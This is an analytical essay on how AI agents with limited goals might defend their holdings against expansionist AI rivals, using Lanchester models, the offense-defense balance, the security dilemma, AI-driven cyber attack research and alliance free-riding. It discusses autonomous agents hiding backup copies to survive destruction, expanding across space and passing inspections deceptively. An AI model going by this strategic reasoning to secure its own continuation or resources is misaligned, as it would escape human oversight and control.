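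Garfinkel and Dafoe graph the model for a front with ten points, where attackers need a local advantage of two to one. A unit is the largest force that fits at one point. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units of attackers break through. With two units each, 1.2 break through, with four, 0.8 do, and with five or more, none do. As both forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit gaps in the defense, and the defender benefits later because those gaps close. They call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

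The same formula applies when a satiable agent would prefer to stay the same size while its rival grows. If the defender stays at two units, an attacker with one unit gets 0.6 through and an attacker with ten gets 6 through. But if the defender has five units, even an attacker with a million gets nothing through, because it can bring at most one unit to bear at any point, and the defender already has half a unit there. The defender has achieved denial with a fixed number of units. That number depends on the length of its front, and a satiable agent with a small holding might have a short one.

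This is much better for the defender than the earlier rule that denial must grow with the rival, because the limit on crowding restricts the attacker, as the narrow pass did at Thermopylae. But the model has only one round, and a much larger rival could send more waves against defenders weakened by the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they haven't studied this in depth, and the question matters a great deal when one side is a thousand times larger than the other.

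Their result agrees with the Lanchester examples that joint growth eventually favors the defender. Under the square law, 436 units of defense destroy 100 of an attacker's 1,000 units. If both sides grow tenfold, the attacker loses 1,000 units to win the same prize of 100, so the attack no longer makes sense. The Lanchester examples have no earlier stage at which joint growth helps the attacker, because there is only one place to attack and so no gaps to find.

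Missile defense is less favorable to the defender. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and the defender wants no more than one missile to get through on average. Under the formula Garfinkel and Dafoe use, if every missile that isn't intercepted hits its target, 16 missiles require 64 interceptors, or four for each missile. But 1,024 missiles require 10,240 interceptors, or ten for each. The defender has to grow faster than the attacker to stay equally safe. It could avoid this only by filling the air around the target with interceptors until no path was open, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that real interceptors could do this without hitting each other. They think, though they are far from certain, that swarms of defensive drones have a better chance, since drones can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn.

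The resources needed to defend against a growing rival can therefore stay flat, grow with the square root of the rival's size, or grow faster than the rival, depending on the weapons. A satiable agent that faces several kinds of attack has to prepare for the worst of them.

### AI and cyber conflict

A software agent's rival will probably try to break into the agent's computers before it builds an army. Lanchester's laws fit this kind of conflict badly because a failed intrusion doesn't destroy the attacker. It uses some computing time and perhaps reveals a secret method that the attacker can't use again. The defender may be unable to make such attacks use up more resources than even a modest prize is worth, so it has to rely more on making them fail.

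Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws and each side finds them at random, the attacker can expect

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero days, where A and D are now the effort each side spends searching, measured in flaws found. With ten flaws, an attacker and a defender who each find one will leave the attacker with an average of 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the average is 2.5, and if each finds ten it is zero. A defender who has found five flaws can't be sure of safety, since a strong enough attacker will find the other five. But a defender who has found all ten is safe from an attacker of any size.

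Better tools for finding flaws increase both sides' effort, so in this model they help attackers first and defenders later. If both sides use similar tools, they might also find the same flaws, which would favor the defender because it could fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, but they think the long-term effect would clearly favor defense if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

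Satiable agents might have an advantage that the model doesn't include. Most organizations keep adding software because they want to do more things, and each addition can bring new flaws. An agent that only has to guard a disk could use a very small program and almost never change it, which would keep N low and fixed. This wouldn't protect it from unforeseen kinds of attack.

There is more recent evidence about how capable attackers are becoming than about the balance between attack and defense. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that at the start of 2025, research prototypes built on large language models could match junior penetration testers, who are paid to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. After developers switched to stronger models released around November 2025, one such prototype's success rate rose by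 a factor of 16 to 25. Another agent, sold by the company XBOW, scored 84.62% on the company's own benchmark.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and restricted public access to it. By July there was a documented case of a language model carrying out a ransomware attack from start to finish. Happe and colleagues conclude that the technology favors attackers in the short term but may eventually give many more people access to good defenses.

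That conclusion is plausible, but none of these results measures how much defenders have improved. Discovering thousands of flaws helps defenders if they can fix the flaws before attackers find them, and hurts defenders otherwise. The 32-step attack was an impressive demonstration of what an attacker could do, but to find out whether the balance had shifted, researchers would have to give the defenders an equally good model.

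Benchmark scores also can't show whether AI is better at attack or defense, because they vary so much between tests of the same skill. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected the best scores they could find as of February 2026. Scores ranged from 0.2% to 54.5% on four tests of generating attacks, and were 12.9% and 77.8% on two tests of detecting vulnerabilities. Stronger models have appeared since.

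Lohn's review is the most cautious of these works. He collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defense does, and 48 other claims about the nature of such conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. One argument for offense is that an attacker needs only one success, and one for defense is that an attacker must get through every layer. Both can be true, since a company might have a thousand entrances that each lead to several locked doors. Lohn finds 44 ways AI may change cyber conflict but doesn't reach an overall conclusion about which side it will favor. He describes his assessments as preliminary, and they are based on a review of arguments rather than on measurements.

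#### Whether defenders need to learn to attack

Zhuo and colleagues argue, mainly on economic grounds, that defenders can't keep up unless they develop offensive skills. Tailored attacks have traditionally taken so much skilled labor that attackers reserved them for valuable targets. AI agents make it cheap to try thousands of targets, so attackers can profit even if most attempts fail.

Suppose a tailored attack uses 1,000 units of resources and succeeds 10% of the time. It is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 10,000 units. If an AI agent reduces the resources needed to one unit, the attack is worthwhile for any prize over 100 units, even if it now succeeds only 1% of the time. Satiable agents with small holdings may have been safe because they had too little to justify an attack, rather than because of their defenses, and they could now become targets.

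According to Zhuo and colleagues, ordinary defensive tools can find flaws but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker will use and how, which a defender can find out by attacking its own systems. They also argue that restrictions on AI models won't prevent misuse, since attackers can run models with published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and train away any refusals. They want developers to build offensive agents, confine them to monitored test environments, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

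There is a good case that a defender benefits from knowing how attackers work, but it is less clear that every defender needs to be able to attack. A satiable agent could hire a specialist to test its systems, or use an agent that had learned from such tests without being able to attack anyone. If it had to learn to attack, it would face pressure to grow in skill as well as resources, and would have to keep improving as attackers did. The same skill would also make it look more dangerous to its neighbors.

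How often a defender has to improve depends on the type of defense. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI. In the model, completely removing a dangerous function protects against its misuse no matter how capable the attacker becomes. Partial safeguards have to be rebuilt as fast as the attacker improves. Detection is the hardest to maintain because it degrades, and the defender has to restore it against the attacker's current capability.

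The paper's numbers are illustrative and it concerns financial institutions, but the distinction is useful. A bank can't remove its ability to make payments, because making payments is its purpose. An agent that wants to preserve a record might be able to disconnect the record from every network. It would then have no need to detect network intruders, though it would still need to guard against someone reaching the record in person.

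### Distance and the expansion of the universe

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a state can use less of its military power the farther from home it fights, although he thought better transport was weakening the effect. Distances between stars are much greater than any on Earth, so space might give defenders a lasting advantage.

Distance mainly delays a rival that ignores its losses. If only one unit in a thousand survives the journey, a rival that doubles its force every year makes up for this in about ten years.

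Against a rival that counts its losses, distance can do much more. Suppose an attacker sends X units and a fraction f of them arrive, with the rest lost on the way or used up as fuel. If the square law governs the battle, its total loss is

X − √(f²X² − D²).

Sending more units reduces the losses in battle but increases the losses in transit. The attacker does best by sending X = D / (f√(1 − f²)), and it then loses D√(1 − f²) / f. The attack doesn't pay if this is at least P, so the defender needs

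D ≥ fP / √(1 − f²).

If an attacker loses part of its force in transit, a fixed amount of defense is enough against a rival of any size. With a prize of 100, that amount is about 702 units for a transit loss of 1%, 206 for a loss of 10%, and 58 for a loss of 50%. Without any transit loss, a defender would need 4,471 units against an attacker with 100,000, and would need more as the attacker grew.

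The same is true of anything an attacker uses up or forgoes in proportion to the force it sends, such as the work its units could have done elsewhere. So under the square law, a rival that takes its losses into account puts endless pressure on a satiable agent only if the rival can assemble and move an enormous force using almost no resources.

An attacker might keep its losses in transit very small, however large its army, by sending one small probe to a star near its target and having the probe build the army there. To prevent this, a satiable agent might have to watch or occupy the space around its holding. It wouldn't have this reason to expand if armies had to travel the whole distance.

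The attacker could also use speed to shorten the defender's warning. If it launches a weapon at 99% of the speed of light from ten light-years away, the light from the launch arrives only about 37 days before the weapon. If the weapon travelled at half the speed of light, the defender would have ten years' warning. Great distance combined with great speed could therefore favor an attacker that only wants to destroy its target, especially if the target is a planet whose position is easy to predict. A small record with copies hidden in many places would be harder to destroy.

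A rival that spreads through space also can't double its resources every year forever. If it expands in all directions at a constant speed and resources are evenly spread, its total resources grow with the cube of time. They double whenever its age increases by about 26%, so after 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes another 260 years. Under the square law with no transit losses, the defense needed would double only when the rival's age had increased by about 59%. A satiable agent would have much longer to respond, if it had survived the rival's earlier, faster growth.

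Assadi discusses a possible future in which agents that use all their resources to copy themselves and claim more space gradually outcompete agents that use some for anything else. This competition takes place at the frontier, where nobody owns anything yet. A satiable agent can stay out of it, and would be at risk only if the winners later turned back toward settled space.

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, groups of galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will eventually be too far apart for anything sent from one to reach another. An agent in one group would then need no defense against an expansionist in another. Cosmic expansion won't protect it from rivals in its own galaxy, where its most dangerous neighbors are likely to be.

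Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that a civilization that has ended competition at home will face it again each time it meets a civilization from another planet. Cosmic expansion limits how many such meetings there can be. Until the last one is over, a satiable agent can't know how large its largest rival will be, so it would do well to choose a defense that doesn't take more resources against a larger rival.

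## Arming when others' aims are unknown

The deterrence calculations assumed a neighbor that would take a satiable agent's holding if it would gain by doing so, but an agent may have to arm before it knows whether its neighbors would do this.

Suppose that an agent would lose 100 units of value if attacked while unarmed, that arming uses up 5 units and stops any attack, and that every expansionist attacks. Arming is then worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeds 5%. An agent with a single neighbor that is 1% likely to be expansionist should stay unarmed. But if it has 20 such neighbors with independent aims, the chance that at least one is expansionist is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the agent should arm even though all 20 are probably satiable. Six such neighbors would be enough to make arming worthwhile.

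The result depends on both assumptions. If only a quarter of expansionists would attack this agent, the chance of an attack falls to 4.9% and arming is no longer worthwhile. If all 20 neighbors are copies of one AI model, they probably share aims, so the chance that any of them is expansionist is closer to 1% than to 18%.

The chance of attack also depends on how well armed the victim is. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) developed the model of arming and attack that *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* later extended. In a setting like this, two states could deter each other and never fight, yet both would be poorer than if they could trust a promise of peace. They might need arms even if each knew what the other wanted, because each might be tempted to attack an undefended neighbor. Satiable agents wouldn't be tempted, so two of them could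 do without arms if they knew each other's aims, but they may not know them.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups live alongside each other without belonging to a larger unit, he argued, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it. Each group acquires power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Schmookler's parable requires at least one tribe bent on conquest, but in Herz's account the dilemma arises even if every group wants only to be safe.

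Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why safety is harder to get between states than within them. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But a British navy large enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis compares the situation to a stag hunt described by Rousseau. The hunters all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag, but if one chases a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter may still chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will.

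Two satiable agents could be in the same position. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each of them, winning a war is worth 80, and losing one is worth 0. If whoever attacks first wins 90% of the time, attacking is worth 72 and being attacked is worth 8. An agent then does better to attack first if it sees more than about a 30% chance that its neighbor will attack, even though both would rather have peace. If the attacker won only 30% of the time, attacking would be worth 24 and being attacked 56, so neither agent would have a reason to attack first.

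Jervis thinks the dilemma is driven most strongly by the harm that comes from trusting someone who turns out to be hostile. States can be more relaxed than people in a state of nature because states are harder to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbor does. AI agents might be able to make themselves hard to destroy by storing copies in many places. In the earlier example, if backups reduced the loss from an attack from 100 to 20, arming wouldn't be worthwhile unless the chance of attack exceeded 25%.

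Satiable agents may be especially prone to the security dilemma. Jervis expects the dilemma to be milder when states have pressing domestic uses for the money they would spend on arms. An agent that has already met its goal has no such competing use for spare resources. It may keep adding to its defenses long after another agent would have stopped, and frighten neighbors that meant it no harm. A satiable agent that slightly preferred to use few resources would alarm its neighbors less.

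Very cautious agents also want more safety than they can all have at once. If three agents each insist on being as strong as the other two combined, at most one of them can succeed. Jervis therefore considers it almost essential that states can expect some allies and only a few enemies.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Forts are easy to classify because they can't advance into enemy territory. Antiaircraft missiles look defensive too, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield.

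The earlier formula for denial shows how the two variables interact. Suppose two equal agents each want to be able to stop everything the other could send. As before, k is the exchange ratio, and let u be the share of an agent's defenses that it could also use to attack. Each agent keeps 10 units against dangers unrelated to its neighbor, and adds u/k units for every unit of defense its neighbor has. So

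D = 10 + (u/k)D, or D = 10 / (1 − u/k), provided that u is less than k.

If u is at least as large as k, each increase provokes one at least as large in return, and the build-up never ends. The table uses invented values of k and u for Jervis's four worlds. It sets k at 2 where defense has the advantage and 0.5 where offense does, and sets u at 1 where offensive and defensive postures look alike and 0.1 where they differ. Jervis was writing about states, so the AI examples only apply his tests to capabilities he didn't consider.

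| World | Jervis's verdict | Defense each agent ends up with | AI capability that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense favored, postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | No limit | Secret vulnerability research while flaws are plentiful |
| Defense favored, postures look alike | Security dilemma, but security requirements may be compatible | 20 | General-purpose computing power protected by well-tested software |
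| Offense favored, postures differ | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | 12.5 | Dormant backup copies that are easy to find and destroy |
| Defense favored, postures differ | Doubly stable | 10.5 | Dormant backup copies that are well hidden |

The 12.5 figure is only what two satiable agents would need against each other. If one of them were an expansionist that had built its forces for attack, the other would need far more. But Jervis argues that it would probably get some warning, because an aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons first, and this usually takes time and is hard to hide.

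Computing power is hard to classify as offensive or defensive because the same processors can be used to detect intruders or to find a way into someone else's system. The amount an agent has may still be informative. Jervis points out that when defense has the advantage, a state can often be safe with fewer arms than its likely adversary, and having so few shows that it can't attack. A satiable agent with 50 units of computing power next to a neighbor with 1,000 would be in a similar position.

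*Copying* can be one of the least threatening capabilities. Jervis's best example of a defensive weapon from the nuclear era is the submarine-launched missile, which can retaliate against cities but is little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. Each side can build as many as it likes without the other having to respond. Dormant copies are similar, because one agent's backups don't threaten another's. But an agent with thousands of backups and enough spare computers to run them might turn them into an attacking force within hours. Its neighbors would then lose the warning that Jervis's argument relies on, so they would have to watch the spare computers more closely than the backups.

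Whether *vulnerability research* is offensive or defensive depends on what the agent does with the flaws it finds. Jervis says that weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret store of software flaws relies on surprise. An agent that reports each flaw to whoever can fix it gives up the surprise and makes everyone who uses the software safer, including the agent's neighbors. But the neighbors can't easily check whether it has kept some flaws back.

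Wrongly believing that offense has the advantage can be as dangerous as offense actually having it. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed that offense had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns favored defense. Jervis thinks the leaders would have been in the doubly stable world if they had understood the technology they already had. AI agents could also overestimate offense if they judged the balance from demonstrations of successful attacks.

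### When everyone arms

If satiable and expansionist agents all arm, an agent can't infer a neighbor's aims from its arms. Suppose 5% of agents are expansionist. If every agent arms, an armed neighbor is still 5% likely to be expansionist. If all the expansionists but only a fifth of the satiable agents arm, an armed neighbor is about 21% likely to be expansionist, and an unarmed one is harmless. An armed neighbor is therefore more alarming when fewer satiable agents arm, so an agent that arms only because it is unusually cautious is more likely to be taken for an expansionist.

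Jervis describes how people misread each other in this situation. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Someone who reasons this way will take a neighbor's objections as proof of hostile intent. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security end up competing and growing more hostile.

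But states can also be too understanding. In the 1930s, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War, the British tended to think that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis says their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the status quo, but it was disastrous against the Germany they faced.

Arms can also make a satiable agent a threat worth removing. Suppose that each unit of defense adds t units to the prize, because it makes the neighbor keener to be rid of the agent. The earlier condition for deterrence by cost, in which P is the prize and s the captured share of defenses, becomes

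D ≥ P / (k − s − t), provided that k is greater than s + t.

With P at 100, k at 2 and s at 0.2, the agent needs 56 units of defense if its arms frighten nobody. If a neighbor with 10,000 units thinks each unit of the agent's defense adds 0.008 percentage points to its own chance of losing everything, t is 0.8 and the agent needs 100 units. If a neighbor with 22,500 units had the same worry, t would be 1.8 and no amount of defense would be enough. Defenses that can't be used to attack anyone keep t close to zero, so they are valuable even if they protect somewhat less well.

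### How much power is enough

Scholars of international relations have two main answers to how much power a state should seek when it can't be sure of others' aims. *Defensive realists*, who follow Kenneth Waltz, recommend a moderate amount. They think states want above all to survive, and that overreaching provokes others to arm or join forces against them. *Offensive realists* recommend as much as possible. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues that a state can never be certain that others have no offensive intentions, so it should always want more power.

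Neither view requires states to be greedy. Mearsheimer argues that states seek power because they are afraid. If he is right, and AI agents are in the same position, a satiable agent would behave much like an expansionist one as long as it had serious rivals.

Defensive and offensive realists disagree partly about whether neighbors respond to what a state does. Defensive realists assume that they do, so restraint makes a state safer. Offensive realism suits the assumption that neighbors expect the worst of everyone anyway, in which case restraint earns no trust and extra arms add little to existing fear. Offensive realists also doubt that the offense-defense balance is a very useful guide, because states can use most weapons for attack or defense. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* gives a reason to reject any single answer. There is never a world government, but the offense-defense balance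 and the ease of telling offense from defense change over time, so the case for cooperation can be strong in one period and weak in another.

Gaining power also tends to create more to defend. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region to guard to protect the "gateways of India", and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Once Britain had taken India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbor and then worry about South Africa and Egypt because they lay near the sea routes. A satiable agent that seizes a buffer zone around its holding could then need another to protect the first.

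For most satiable agents, defensive realism seems to be the better guide. They gain only safety from conquest, and they can be safe with limited resources when they can deter rivals by making an attack not worth the resources it would take. The case for offensive realism is strongest where attacking takes very few resources and nobody can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. But even there, an agent with a hundredth of its rival's resources can't realistically become the strongest, and trying may only get it attacked sooner.

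### Proving that an agent's aims are limited

A satiable agent has an advantage in showing what it wants, because it can give up the means of growth and lose little that it values. Suppose it destroys a launcher that could have brought in 1,000,000 units of resources from space. It would hardly miss them, but an expansionist that did the same to appear harmless would give up 1,000,000 units that it wants. Economists call such an action a *costly signal*, because the wrong sort of agent would lose too much by imitating it. The signal works only if the action is hard to undo. An expansionist that could rebuild its launcher next year might willingly destroy it today if that persuaded its neighbors to disarm.

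AI agents might also be able to prove their aims more directly. Assadi describes a fairly common view among futurist writers that advanced AI systems will coordinate far more easily than people do. They could share their code to show how they will behave, and modify themselves so that they must keep their promises.

This would help with two obstacles to peace that Assadi takes from earlier work by Fearon. The parties may lack information about each other, and they may be unable to commit to an agreement. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by splitting the disputed resources 60/40. But the weaker country has no guarantee that the stronger one won't make new demands once it has its 60%. A satiable agent faces this danger whenever it gives something up to an expansionist.

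Assadi discusses several ways to make commitments binding. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums in escrow and lose them if they break the agreement, and Assadi thinks this could also work for peace treaties. If a rival stood to gain 100 units by attacking a satiable agent, a deposit of more than 100 from the rival would remove the temptation, even if the agent had no defenses. But the deposit must be somewhere the rival can't seize it. If both sides must make deposits, a satiable agent that owns only what its goal requires has nothing to spare. Assadi also mentions "treaty bots", robots that former adversaries would build together to enforce their agreements.

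Adversaries have to trust what they build together, which is difficult. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which contestants wrote inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to compare a measurement of an object with one from a trusted reference object and report only whether the object was a nuclear weapon. Contestants had to write code that looked innocent to expert judges but let a cheating state get credit for dismantling fake weapons. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analyzed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon.

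If people can hide a trick like this in code that experts read line by line, a superhuman programmer could presumably hide a better one. Assadi reports Lennart Heim's remark that the trick might not have worked in a language that allows formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. But the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved.

Sharing code may reveal even less when the agent is a learned system. Assadi argues that if future AI systems resemble much larger versions of today's, their "code" may be no more transparent to them, or easier to modify at will, than our brains are to us. A neighbor could receive every parameter of such a system and still not know whether it would attack. The neighbor would also need to know that this was the system running, and that the agent didn't control other systems elsewhere. Assadi allows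 that AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others would trust them, but he thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favor transparency over deception.

#### How good an inspection would have to be

A satiable agent can stay unarmed without proof that its neighbors are satiable, as long as it has enough evidence to bring the chance of attack below the level at which arming is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the agent has 20 neighbors, each 1% likely to be expansionist. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of expansionists but wrongly flags 10% of satiable agents. If all 20 neighbors pass, the chance that at least one is expansionist falls from 18% to about 2%, and the agent can stay unarmed.

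False alarms matter a great deal when an agent has many neighbors. With 20 neighbors, at least one will fail the inspection about nine times in ten, usually by mistake. A neighbor that fails has an 8% chance of being expansionist, which is enough to make the agent arm. If the inspection wrongly flagged only 1% of satiable agents, all 20 neighbors would pass about two-thirds of the time.

The bigger problem is that expansionists will try to pass inspection. An inspection that catches 90% of careless expansionists might catch only 10% of those that have prepared for it. Even with few false alarms, clean results from all 20 neighbors would then leave the danger at about 17%, only slightly lower than before the inspections.

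Inspections can also endanger the agent that submits to them. Assadi notes that if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, it might find it hard to avoid helping an enemy destroy them. An agent that showed a neighbor its hidden backups would have the same problem. Assadi suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day let parties share only the information they need for bargaining. An agent might then prove, without revealing where its backups were, that it had enough of them to survive, but nobody has shown how to prove an agent's aims this way.

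Aims can also change. Jervis notes that leaders can't bind their successors, so even a perfect inspection can't guarantee that a peaceful state will remain peaceful. If a satiable neighbor has a 0.1% chance of becoming expansionist each year, it has about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century. AI agents might keep their aims more reliably than states do. Assadi observes that they don't have to age or die, might use error correction to preserve their values, and could perhaps return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. But the ability to reset an agent's goals may also allow someone to replace them.

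Verifying what an agent can do may be more practical than verifying what it wants, because a large stock of machinery is probably harder to hide than an intention. A neighbor that can confirm that an agent has few computers and no means of sending forces abroad doesn't need to understand its goals. This approach relies on Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive postures. It works poorly for software attacks, which may need little machinery.

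Agents that can't verify everything at once could still disarm gradually. Jervis recommends breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word before going further. If two agents with 50 units of arms each give up 5 at a time, one that cheats gains an advantage of only 5 before the other notices. The last few steps are the riskiest, because an advantage of 5 units matters much more against a neighbor with none than against one with 45.

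## Sharing the cost of protection in coalitions

Agents that can't disarm may still be able to share the burden of arming. Suppose 100 satiable agents, each with a prize of 100 units, live within reach of an expansionist that can send a force of 100,000. They form a coalition and combine their defenses into a single force. An attacker that defeats this force can take everything the members hold, so the coalition's prize is 10,000 units.

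Under the square law, where a larger attacker loses fewer units, an agent alone needs 4,471 units of defense to make an attack unprofitable. The coalition needs 43,589, or 436 for each member. Under the linear law, where the attacker loses one unit for each unit it destroys, the coalition needs 10,000, or 100 for each member, the same as each would need alone.

If n members each have a prize of P and the rival has a force of A, the square law requires each member to contribute

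√(2(A/n)P − P²).

This is the formula for a lone agent facing a force of A/n. Each member of a coalition of 100 therefore needs the same defense as a lone agent whose rival has 1,000 units instead of 100,000. Denial follows the same rule under either law, because the coalition has to match the rival's force only once. The table gives the defense each member needs against a force of 100,000.

| Members | Deterrence by cost, linear law | Deterrence by cost, square law | Denial |
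|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,471 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,411 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 436 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pooling saves the most when a lone agent would be worst off, but it may save nothing if distance already limits what an agent needs. Against a rival that loses 10% of its force in transit, a lone agent needs about 206 units, regardless of the rival's size. This requirement grows in proportion to the prize, so a coalition of 100 agents needs about 20,600 units, and each member still contributes 206.

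The members' forces also have to reach the battle together. If each agent keeps its 436 units at home and the rival attacks them one at a time, the rival loses only about 95 units in taking all 100 holdings, compared with 10,000 if it had fought the united coalition. Agents scattered over many star systems might be too far apart to help each other in time.

Pooling doesn't end the need to grow, either. If the rival doubles to 200,000, the coalition needs 62,450 units, or about 624 each. Once the rival has grown a hundredfold, each member needs 4,471 again. If the rival doubles every year, a coalition of 100 reaches that point in a bit less than seven years, unless it keeps recruiting.

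### Defenses that serve every member

Some defenses take the same resources whether they protect one agent or a hundred. Suppose that finding and fixing the flaws in a widely used program takes 2,000 units of resources. An agent working alone uses all 2,000, while 100 agents that share their patches contribute 20 each. This saving doesn't depend on which of Lanchester's laws applies.

Warnings can save even more. Suppose a new method of intrusion takes 500 units to develop and captures a holding of 100 units each time it works. It could bring in 10,000 units against 100 agents that don't warn each other. If the first victim's warning lets the other 99 close the gap, the method brings in only 100, and a rival has no reason to develop it. A rival could get around this by attacking every agent at once. Sharing software has a similar drawback, because any flaw the coalition misses will be in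 every member's systems.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat deterrence as a collective good. By their definition, a good is collective if an organization can't practically keep it from those who don't pay, or if supplying it to one more member costs little or nothing. They thought that once NATO had paid to defend France and Germany against a Soviet attack, the extra cost of defending Belgium was negligible. They admit that more territory normally needs more forces if the allies have to fight.

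In the invented example, the amount another member adds to the coalition's total requirement lies between these cases. Under the square law, a 101st agent adds about 206 units. If it contributes an equal share, about 434, the others each contribute slightly less than before. Under the linear law, it adds 100 units and contributes 100, so the others gain nothing by admitting it.

### Why members pay too little

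An agent that benefits from a defense whether or not it pays has a reason to let others pay, which economists call *free riding*. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the problem with two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values every unit of defense more than Little Atlantis does, but each unit costs them the same.

Suppose a unit of defense costs 1. Big Atlantis gains 4 from the first unit, and the gain falls steadily to zero by the 100th. Little Atlantis gains half as much from each unit. Alone, Big Atlantis would build 75 units and Little Atlantis 50. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still builds 75, and Little Atlantis builds nothing because the next unit would be worth only about 0.5 to it. That unit would be worth about 1.5 to both together, and they would do best with about 83 units. The alliance therefore has about 8 units too few, and Big Atlantis pays for all 75.

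Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defense was 0.49. Members had agreed to pay fixed percentages of every expense for common pipelines and supply depots, and the richer countries paid a smaller share of their incomes toward these. This may be partly because the depots were mostly in the smaller countries and eventually became their property.

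The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had troops and interests all over the world and would have spent more than Denmark even if nobody had been free riding. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) make this point and instead look at how the smaller allies' spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988. Most of the smaller allies did free-ride, but the smallest did so no more than the rest. When Portugal is left out as an outlier, countries close to the Soviet bloc free-rode less, so danger seems to have mattered more than size.

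The reasoning may also apply poorly to deterrence by cost, because a coalition's defense can fail if even one member doesn't contribute. Suppose one of the 100 agents withholds its 436 units, and the rest guard their own 99 holdings. They now need about 43,382 units and have 43,153. The rival would lose about 9,790 units by attacking and gain 9,900, so it attacks. It can then take the holdout's 100 units while losing about one unit. If the members know this, each has a strong reason to contribute as long as the others do.

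Uncertainty about the rival's force weakens that reason. If that force could be from 50,000 to 150,000, the coalition might need between 30,000 and 53,852 units. If every requirement in that range is equally likely, an agent that withholds 436 units raises the chance of disaster by only about 1.8 percentage points. An agent that would have to give up something important to supply those units might take the risk.

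#### Making members contribute

A coalition could threaten to expel members that don't contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that large allies can make this threat believable, because a common enemy would grow stronger by conquering the expelled member. But a rival with 100,000 units would grow by only 0.1% if it captured a member with 100, so a coalition could abandon one such member without strengthening the rival much, though not fifty. Barbara Elias examined 144 requests that the United States made to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode about 45% of the time, and their likelihood of free-riding depended on whether the larger ally could exclude them.

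E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes the evidence linking an ally's size to free riding as mixed at best, and puts more weight on bargaining. The United States threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany and South Korea unless they contributed more. The threats worked fairly well because both countries bordered an enemy. American pressure had much less effect in the 1970s on Japan, which was separated from its potential enemies by water.

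A gentler remedy is to fix the share of the common defense that each member must provide. If each of 100 members must provide 1% of any addition, a member that votes for 100 more units provides 1 and is protected by all 100. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend arrangements of this kind, or merging the allies into a single union that can require contributions. A formal treaty may also help, because a state that ratifies one stakes its reputation on keeping it, as Lanoszka notes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*. Reputation would restrain an AI agent only if it expected to need partners again.

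### Whether satiable agents would shirk more

A satiable agent with a small holding resembles Little Atlantis, but it might still contribute to the common defense. In the theory, an ally's contribution depends on how much it values defense, and an agent that would lose its entire purpose along with its holding might value defense very highly.

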